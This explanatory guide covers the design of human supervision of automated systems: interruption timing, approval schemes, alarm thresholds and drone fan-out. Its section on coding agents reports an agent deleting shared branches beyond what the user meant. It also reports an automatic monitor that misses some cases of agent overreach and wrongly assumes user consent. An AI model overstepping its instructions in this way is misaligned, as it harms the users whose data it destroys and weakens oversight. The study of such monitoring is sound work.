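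They also proved that no score calculated for each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, agent A's task is urgent, but A has a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer in the records. Agent B's task is less urgent, and B has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If agent C joins them with a question that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first, because A will probably find its answer while the person helps B, which leaves the person free for C.

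In simulations, a policy based on how much the tasks in each pair delay each other cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average, compared with three standard rules. The policy assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the system knows each search's chance of success. It also assumes that the cost of answering stays the same when the person switches between unrelated tasks, which research on task resumption makes doubtful.

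### Two things to estimate

The software has to estimate the person's state as well as their goal. In the delivery example, let q be the probability that the operator is busy. The expected utility of asking is then 0.7 + 0.1p − 0.2q. When p is 0.625, acting and staying silent are equally good, and asking is better than both only if q is below about 0.69. Software that estimates the goal fairly well can still make the wrong choice if its estimate of how busy the operator is is inaccurate.

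Signs of a person's state are easy to misread. A still mouse could mean that a drone operator is idle or concentrating on the map. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports 398 interventions by a programming assistant, of which users took up 53 per cent, ignored 35 per cent and found 12 per cent disruptive. Intervening between tasks generally worked well, but treating selected code or a new comment as a sign that the programmer wanted help produced many false positives.

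Some rules avoid part of the problem by using a cruder estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) treats interruptions as most disruptive just after its last question, then steadily less so until the estimate reaches a minimum. It asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds this estimate. The rule prevents a burst of questions without having to detect whether anyone is busy, but it doesn't account for how much the answer matters. A drone may be very uncertain about which of two equally good landing pads the operator prefers, but it should choose one without asking.

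Errors in p can also lead the software to make the wrong choice. If it estimates p at 0.8 when the true value is 0.6, it acts, with an expected utility of 0.6, when asking would have given 0.76. The company can check the estimates by grouping past cases by their estimated probability. Operators should have wanted about 80 per cent of the changes that the software rated at about 0.8.

### Knowing what silence means

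A machine that decides when to speak is harder to predict, even if its estimates are perfect. If the drone software stays silent about a customer's message, it may have found nothing to do, put the probability just under its threshold, or classed the operator as busy. Under a limit on questions like Zhang and colleagues', it may also have used up its questions and acted on a guess. An operator who can't tell which of these happened has to check the messages anyway or risk wrongly assuming that nothing needs doing. Software that keeps learning makes this harder, because the meaning of its silence may change from month to month.

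A fixed rule is easier to learn, and the designer can estimate how much utility it loses. If the software always asks when p is between 0.43 and 0.78, each question to a busy operator loses about 0.06 to 0.2 of utility compared with the best choice. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for the operator always knowing when to expect a question. For events that could cause serious harm, such as a failing battery, the company should decide in advance when the software must contact the operator, and should not count those messages toward any limit on questions.

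LookOut had an option that made its silence easier to interpret. In manual mode, it acted only when the user clicked its icon, but it could put a red tick on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. Pointing at the icon showed what it would have done. The drone software could also list the changes it considered but did not make, and mark each guess it made without asking, so that the operator could review both at the next quiet moment.

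## Choosing which actions need approval

Requiring approval before an automated system acts protects people only if someone reads the request properly. The designer has to decide which actions should require approval and what the system should do if no one responds.

### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine waits for approval. Under management by exception, usually level 6, it acts unless the supervisor objects in time. A conscientious supervisor reads nearly as much under either, so the choice matters most when the supervisor is busy.

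| | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor has to do | Read each proposal and answer it | Read each proposal and stop the bad ones |
| When | At any time, though the machine waits until then | Before the veto period ends |
| If the supervisor is busy | The work stops | The machine acts unchecked |
| What an unread proposal costs | Delay | Any harm that a wrong action does |

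Suppose, for illustration, that a busy drone operator takes two minutes to get to a proposal, that each minute of delay costs £1, and that one proposal in 100 is wrong. Consent then costs £2 each time the operator is busy. In return, the company gets a chance that the operator will stop a wrong action. If h is the share of wrong proposals that the operator notices, and K is the damage that each one would do, consent is worth the delay when:

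h × K/100 > 2, so K > 200/h

If the operator notices every wrong proposal, requiring consent is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than £200. If the operator notices only half of them, the threshold rises to £400. A wrong delivery slot probably costs less than either amount, and a landing in a school playground could cost far more.

Experiments with simulated military drones have given mixed results. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes work by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised up to four drones. Performance, situation awareness and trust were best when the automation needed the operator's consent to act. But *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) reports that the first of Ruff's two studies found this advantage and the second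 found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four attack drones. In the exception version, the computer armed and fired the weapons on schedule unless the operator vetoed the action, which they could do for up to 30 seconds beforehand. Operators using this version showed signs of automation bias. Yet Cummings and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that supervising by exception can improve performance. The two findings are compatible, because a machine that is usually right gets more done when it doesn't have to wait for approval.

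Requiring consent doesn't prevent automation bias either. In another experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators approved or rejected plans for up to eight combat drones. They got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they hit more things that weren't targets.

The best-known failure of management by exception happened during the Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, but also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training. Even a sceptical operator might not have found a reason to object in that time.

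Some forms of management by exception have no veto button, and the supervisor must decide when to step in. In the 1990s, planners proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers dealt only with exceptions. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the rules of this future system and asked them to resolve an incident. An aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting near two crossing streams of traffic. Taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once would have caused a scramble, and the group did not yet know which ones were in danger. Waiting would have made that clearer but left little time to help. The group rejected several options and finally asked whether they had to do anything. They worked from still pictures with no time limit, so real controllers would have had even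 less opportunity to gather evidence.

### What pilots missed when they approved

Olson and Sarter's survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation Management Strategies* (2000), found that they strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical.

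*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots could give informed consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct what the automation proposed.

The conflicts were of two types defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself doesn't fit the flight, as when a pilot is cleared to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unwanted way.

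Pilots were often unable to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2000) gives the example of a flight management computer that may delete the altitude limits already entered for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway. Deleting them makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is moving to a parallel runway. A pilot who checks that the computer has accepted the new runway has no particular reason to look for missing limits.

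Olson reports that nearly 25 per cent of pilots who opened the computer page containing the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots whose automation loaded clearances automatically were also less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice the impossible descent. In the dissertation behind this work, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection, so pilots who were generally suspicious of the automation still needed to know what to look for.

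These pilots met a conflict in every descent, far more often than they would in normal flying, so they had more reason to be alert than an airline crew whose last hundred approvals were all correct.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent may prompt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day to allow or refuse a command before it runs. Nearly all of these commands are harmless, which encourages habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. Habituation differs from the vigilance decrement in that the person still responds every time, so the log shows an approval for each command whether or not anyone read the command.

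Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. The company, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew the researchers were evaluating them but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

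Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been reading less carefully from the start.

An automatic check, in which a separate AI model judges each command, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic sells this check as part of Claude Code and announced the results while making it the default for many customers. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with their own files at risk might read more carefully, although the testers had another reason to be careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The exact catch rate may not apply to ordinary work, but a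 company should not assume, without testing its developers, that they catch most dangerous commands.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a user who judged every prompt correctly would also approve almost all of them if almost all were safe. People rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, so they do push back on some requests. But developers can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so the two percentages aren't comparable measures of attention.

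The evidence that people find the prompts a burden is clearer. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Asking for approval too often can therefore lead people to turn it off entirely.

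Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Code review can't replace action approval, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

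The 61 per cent figure counts developers who often skipped close review for at least one of the seven types of action in the survey, so they did not necessarily approve everything unread. The share of all respondents who often skipped close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable because the action was familiar or low-risk.

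Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve with less scrutiny, and they did not compensate with other safeguards. Warning people about the danger is therefore unlikely to be enough.

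The survey also shows that workload is a poor guide to how easy supervision is. Of the respondents, 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were also more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. These findings are all self-reported by volunteers, whom the researchers did not choose to represent developers in general.

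### What it costs to catch one dangerous action

A designer can estimate how much reading goes into each dangerous action that approval stops. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous and h is the share of those that the reader catches, then:

prompts per catch = 1/(p × h)

Suppose a developer gets 100 approval prompts a day and spends eight seconds on each, and that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. These figures are illustrative. If the developer catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they will read on average 1/(0.001 × 0.136), or about 7,350 prompts, for each catch. That is about 16 hours of reading spread over 74 working days. In that time, the developer will also approve about six dangerous actions.

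If the reviewer also needs ten seconds to reorient at each prompt, the total rises from 16 hours to 37. The approvals may still be worth having. At £50 an hour, 16 hours of reading costs about £820, a small price for stopping a command that would have erased a customer database. But if one such command can do that much damage, the company can't accept six others getting through.

The next table shows how the workload changes with the way people read. The 5 per cent rate is also Anthropic's, and the 80 per cent rate is illustrative.

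| What the developer reads | Share caught | Reading per day | Days per catch | Reading per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 8 seconds each | 13.6% | 13 minutes | 74 | 16 hours |
| The same, at the rate after 50 prompts | 5% | 13 minutes | 200 | 44 hours |
| 100 prompts, 30 seconds each | 80% | 50 minutes | 12.5 | 10 hours |
| 5 prompts, 60 seconds each | 80% | 5 minutes | 12.5 | 1 hour |

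Careful reading takes less time than glancing per dangerous action caught, but few people will spend 50 minutes a day reading commands that are nearly all harmless. In the last row, the system avoids this by asking only about the five riskiest actions, so that one prompt in 50 is dangerous. This assumes the designer can identify those five in advance.

The share of wrong proposals an operator catches also affects when approval is worth the delay. In the earlier drone example, the threshold would rise from £200 of damage to about £1,470 if the operator noticed only 13.6 per cent of wrong proposals.

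### Asking for fewer approvals

One way to ask for approval less often is to have the person approve a plan instead of each step. This suits the mistakes that developers most often correct, because a person can catch a misunderstanding by reading a plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command.

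A person who approves a good plan can still miss a harmful step that nobody thought to mention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. This resembles the implementation conflicts that pilots found hardest to detect, in which the automation did more than they expected. Approving a plan doesn't help the person catch such a step unless the plan also lists what the agent may delete, send or change.

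Another option is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, and let the machine carry out the rest. The person then gets fewer prompts, each with more at stake. But the designer has to sort the actions correctly, and the same action may be reversible in one place and not in another. Deleting a file, for example, can be undone if there is a backup. Being able to undo a mistake also helps only if somebody notices it in time, so this choice moves some of the work from approving actions to reviewing results. Teams should agree on which actions need approval, since Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied far more between developers than between kinds of work.

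Restricting what the machine can reach takes no attention while it runs. A coding agent might work in a sandbox, an isolated area with no access to the company's live systems, and a drone might be confined to a mapped corridor. But the restrictions take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that a task requiring network access breaks the isolation. People will loosen limits that keep them from getting work done, and if the limits are too loose, the machine can still do damage inside them, such as deleting the only copy of a file it was supposed to edit.

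The designer can also automate the check. At the illustrative rate of one dangerous action every ten days, a person who catches 13.6 per cent of them lets one through about every 12 days, while an automatic check that catches 89 per cent lets one through about every 91 days. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

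An automatic check can also do worse on real mistakes than on obvious ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It usually classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, which can force the agent to find another way to do the job. Claude Code returns to manual approval when the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so a person who is out of practice takes over a session that is already going wrong. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

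Keeping the ordinary prompts as a second layer would have added little in the experiment. Testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have stopped about 16. A person is more useful as a second layer if they have information the check lacks, such as whether anyone else is using the database.

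The drone company could combine all four approaches. It could keep the drones inside a mapped corridor, have the operator approve each day's routes, use a separate program to check detours, and require consent only for landing outside a depot. That consent works only if the drone can wait safely, so the software has to request it while the drone still has enough battery to hover until the operator answers and then reach another landing site if the operator refuses.

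## Setting alarm thresholds

An alarm lets an operator monitor a system without watching it continuously. A drone operator, for example, can plan routes and check a battery only when its alarm sounds. How much attention this saves depends largely on the alarm's threshold, which is the amount of evidence of a fault needed to trigger it.

Signal detection theory applies to alarms as well as to human watchers. A failing battery and a healthy one in a cold wind can give similar readings, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the designer needs better sensors or software, which would raise the alarm's sensitivity (d′).

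False alarms pile up when real events are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the software checks batteries 1,000 times and that one of those checks coincides with a real failure. The alarm detects 95 per cent of failures and also sounds on 2 per cent of the other checks. On average, that gives:

real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 999 × 0.02 = 19.98

The operator gets about 21 alarms, of which under 5 per cent are real. The table compares this threshold with two others. The alarm's d′ is 3.7 at all three.

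| Threshold | Failures detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 3 | 27% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 21 | 4.5% |
| Low | 99% | 8.5% | 86 | 1.2% |

Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent quadruples the number of alarms. At 95 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for half of the alarms to be real.

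### Compliance and reliance

A supervisor has to interpret both an alarm's sound and its silence. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the responses to these compliance and reliance. A compliant operator turns to the problem quickly when the alarm sounds. An operator who relies on the alarm assumes that all is well while it is silent and gives full attention to other work.

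An operator can have good reason to doubt a system's alarms but almost none to doubt its silence. At the medium threshold, fewer than one alarm in 20 is real, but only about one in 20,000 checks without an alarm misses a failure. In principle, then, false alarms should reduce only compliance with alarms, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence.

### How each kind of error affects the supervisor

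Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this by tracking the eye movements of 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. Some had no alarm, and some had one that was always right. The others had an alarm that was 60 per cent reliable. Over ten failures, it produced either three false alarms and one miss, or one false alarm and three misses.

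| | No alarm | Always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges after an alarm when busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

As expected, pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures relied on it less. They watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm and seemed to find fewer targets on the ground, although that difference was not clearly significant. When their alarm did sound, they looked at once. Pilots with the other unreliable alarm took 16 seconds to look, then about seven more to check the gauges before responding. When busy, both groups detected fewer failures than pilots with no alarm.

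False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, since pilots who got them watched the gauges about as much as pilots without an alarm. The groups were too small to settle this, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students keep a drifting marker on target while watching a gauge made deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another never gave a false alarm but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

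Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds. They evidently checked the gauge, but they still accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms.

The false alarms also disrupted the other task. Because this alarm never missed a failure, students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But even during silence, they kept the marker on target less well than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests they were still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss, so false alarms damage their trust in the whole system more. Another possible reason is that people look at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm.

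Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. But an alarm that sounds in 80 per cent of normal cases is an extreme example, and a more moderate change of threshold had the opposite result. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a similar tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The first 12 pilots had an alert with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Another 12 had one with a lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group was much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (a d′ of 3.38, against 1.89) and tracked better.

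Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of this improvement, and some of it may be due to differences between the two groups. They also warned against extending the result to rare events. About 70 per cent of the alerts in the second group were true, compared with 56 per cent in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm condition and under 5 per cent in the battery example. Designers can probably lower the threshold of a trustworthy alarm somewhat, but these experiments don't show what happens when nearly every alarm is false.

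### How reliable an alarm has to be

Designers often want to know how reliable an alarm must be to be worth installing. The usual figure is about 70 per cent, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent.

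Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, in standard deviations, instead of its statistical significance. Their line was:

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated effect of an aid crosses zero at 65 per cent reliability, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. All the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group, one of them the journal version of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Without those two studies, the data show no level of reliability at which an aid starts to do harm.

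Several aids near or below the 70 per cent line clearly helped. One that was 67 per cent reliable greatly improved performance on a visual search task, and one that was 71 per cent reliable helped drivers. In every study that Rein and colleagues included, people could see the raw data behind the aid's advice, so they had a chance to catch its mistakes. Most of the clear benefits came when people had only the aided task to do. The drone experiment fits this pattern. Pilots who weren't busy detected every failure, and both 60 per cent reliable alarms cut their response time from about seven seconds to about three. An unreliable alarm is therefore more likely to help someone who has time to check it.

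Overall reliability is also a misleading measure when events are rare, because it counts every correct silence as a success. The battery alarm at the medium threshold is 98 per cent reliable, even though more than 95 per cent of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be 99.9 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues encountered this problem with Conflict Probe, software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above 72 per cent when they included a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly predicted no conflict, and below 39 per cent when they included none. A designer should measure separately what share of real events the alarm detects and what share of its alarms are real.

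### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when people respond late, or not at all, to true alarms because they have had so many false ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) report in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that health care studies had already linked false alarms to this behaviour, and that it had been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions. They looked for the effect in real air traffic control by examining radar records around 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45 per cent were false, and the share at individual centres ranged from 28 to 58 per cent.

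Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that controllers responded more slowly there. Controllers were already watching the traffic and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert was a backup to their own monitoring. A drone operator who has stopped looking at the batteries would not have that monitoring to rely on after missing an alert.

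The comparison is also limited because the conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers only five facilities. Other estimates of the share of false alarms are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at US en route centres were nuisances. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which examines conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, warns that controllers may start to ignore alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as the system's other alarms.

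A controller who doesn't respond to an alert hasn't necessarily ignored it. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. An investigator looking for a cry wolf effect has to separate true alerts from false ones and check whether the person had already acted.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several levels that indicate how likely a real event is. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, explain why this might help. People who get many false alarms may ignore them, which is unsafe, or check them all, which takes time from other work. With a graded alarm, they can check the likely events first.

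In the battery example, suppose the software gives a red alarm above the high threshold and an amber one between the medium and high thresholds. The operator then gets about three red alarms and 18 amber ones in 1,000 checks. About one red alarm in four is real, but only one amber alarm in 120. The colours separate the alarms well, but it is unclear whether the operator should respond to amber at all.

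Experiments disagree about whether people benefit from extra alarm levels. In Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, people made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-level system, more with three levels, and the most with an on-off alarm. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a middle level to their collision alert, and in their first experiment it made tracking worse. Their middle level covered only the hardest cases, about half of which were real conflicts, so pilots still had to judge for themselves whether a conflict was real. A middle level is more useful if it comes with a clear instruction, such as "check this battery before the next take-off".

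### Counting the supervisor's time

The best threshold depends on how common real events are, what a missed one costs and what it costs to respond to an alarm. If each response costs c in the supervisor's time, and each missed event does damage K, then:

total cost = alarms × c + missed events × K

An alarm is worth sounding when the probability that it is real exceeds c/K, where c is the cost of responding and K is the cost of a missed failure. If a response costs 50 pence and a failed battery costs £500, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of failure is above one in 1,000. A well-chosen threshold can therefore produce mostly false alarms.

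The next table applies the cost formula to the three thresholds, assuming that each alarm takes one minute of the operator's time, including reorientation, and that a minute costs 50 pence. All figures are illustrative and cover 1,000 checks.

| Threshold | Time spent on alarms | Total cost if a missed failure costs £500 | Total cost if a missed failure costs £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 minutes | £101 | £1,001 |
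| Medium | 21 minutes | £35 | £260 |
| Low | 86 minutes | £48 | £93 |

The medium threshold is cheapest at £500, and the low threshold is cheapest at £5,000. But if the fleet's software makes 1,000 checks an hour, the low threshold creates 86 minutes of work an hour, which one person can't do. The company would have to hire a second operator, improve the sensors or have another program check the alarms first. Even the medium threshold takes up more than a third of the operator's hour, leaving less time for detour approvals and other duties.

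These totals also assume that the operator responds to every alarm. If the operator ignores some alarms at random at the medium threshold, the share of failures caught falls in proportion. If the operator responds to fewer than 84 per cent of the medium-threshold alarms (0.80/0.95), the company would catch more failures with the high threshold, provided the operator responded to every alarm at that setting. The pilots in the drone experiment were well below 84 per cent. Their false-alarm version signalled nine failures in ten, but they detected only 42 per cent of failures when busy.

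If the threshold is raised, the operator may also start watching the batteries again. In the same experiment, pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures spent 13 percentage points more of their time looking at the gauges than pilots with a perfect alarm. For the drone operator, that would be about eight minutes an hour, nearly half of the 18 minutes saved by moving from the medium threshold to the high one. Before choosing, the company should therefore try both thresholds while operators do their usual other work, and record how many alarms they answer and how often they check the batteries while the alarm is silent.

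## Deciding how many machines one person can supervise

A company that automates its drones usually wants one operator to look after several of them. Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise the fan-out, and they estimate it from interaction time and neglect time. Interaction time is how long a machine occupies its supervisor each time it needs attention. Neglect time is how long the supervisor can then leave the machine alone before its performance becomes unacceptable.

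While one machine runs unattended, the supervisor can deal with others. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of others, and adding the first machine gives the total:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In the attention budget for a single drone, the drone that flew alone called for help twice an hour, and each call took 90 seconds. Calls therefore come 30 minutes apart, which leaves 1,710 seconds of neglect time between them:

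fan-out = 1,710/90 + 1 = 20

These figures, like all the drone figures that follow, are illustrative. No real operator would reach the ceiling of twenty, because that would require working every second of the hour, with each drone's call arriving just as the previous one ends.

### Fan-out in a robot maze

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Eight people raced each other for prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

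| What the robot does at an obstacle | Average robots moving, dense maze | Average robots moving, sparser maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round what it can see | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Smarter robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. Fan-out also depended on the interface. With a smaller display that made people scroll, average fan-out for the planning robots in the dense maze fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

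Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by putting a robot at a random spot and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The results were much too high because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave short instructions when they didn't trust the robot with long ones. A drone company that tests its software without operators is likely to overestimate neglect time in the same way.

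A high fan-out is not always a good result. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, the average number moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because fast robots reach the next obstacle sooner. But 1.6 robots at five times the speed cover nearly twice as much ground as 4.4 slow ones. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot that accepted orders in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the supervisor would be worse off.

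### Machines that wait for help

The basic formula leaves out some of the time machines spend waiting for a person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe three reasons a machine waits. The person needs time to understand and solve the problem, which interaction time already includes. Other machines may be ahead in the queue, since people can solve only one complex problem at a time. The person may also not notice for seconds or even minutes that the machine needs help.

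They add the last two to the formula as waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the drone operator takes a minute to notice each call, for example, the fan-out drops from 20 to about 12 (1,710/150 + 1).

To measure the effect of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell used their simulator with four attack drones per operator. Course slides from MIT list four versions of the system, ranging from step-by-step control to management by exception. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators were slow to notice that a drone needed attention. Even under management by exception, which should produce few queues, the cut was 36 per cent. A louder or better-placed alert may therefore increase fan-out more than a drone that needs slightly less attention.

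The percentages are less certain. The capacities were calculated rather than observed, because the number of drones was always four. The formula also counts all of a machine's waiting time as time taken from the operator, even though the operator may be helping another machine during the wait. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. In earlier simulator experiments that they review, one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending partly on how much the aircraft could do alone.

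### The 70 per cent limit

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that rule, the drone operator should supervise 14 drones, whose 28 calls an hour take 42 minutes to handle.

Queueing theory gives another reason to leave slack. In the simplest model, calls arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly around an average, and one person answers them in turn. If u is the share of time the person is busy, then:

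average wait = interaction time × u/(1 − u)

With 14 drones, this is 90 × 0.7/0.3 = 210 seconds, or 3.5 minutes. The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast:

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 2% |
| 14 | 70% | 3.5 minutes | 9% |
| 16 | 80% | 6 minutes | 21% |
| 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 46% |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

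The last column matters most if a drone can hover for only ten minutes. With 14 drones, the operator would respond too late to two or three calls each hour. With ten drones, this would happen about once every three hours, which may still be too often. A deadline like this can limit the number of drones more strictly than the operator's workload does.

The model is pessimistic in two respects. If every call took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait with 14 drones would halve. The model also assumes that calls keep coming at the same rate however many drones are stuck, but a drone that is already waiting can't call again. Allowing for that cuts the wait with 14 drones to about two minutes. With 20 drones, the wait becomes finite, at four to five minutes, but three or four drones would be out of action at any moment.

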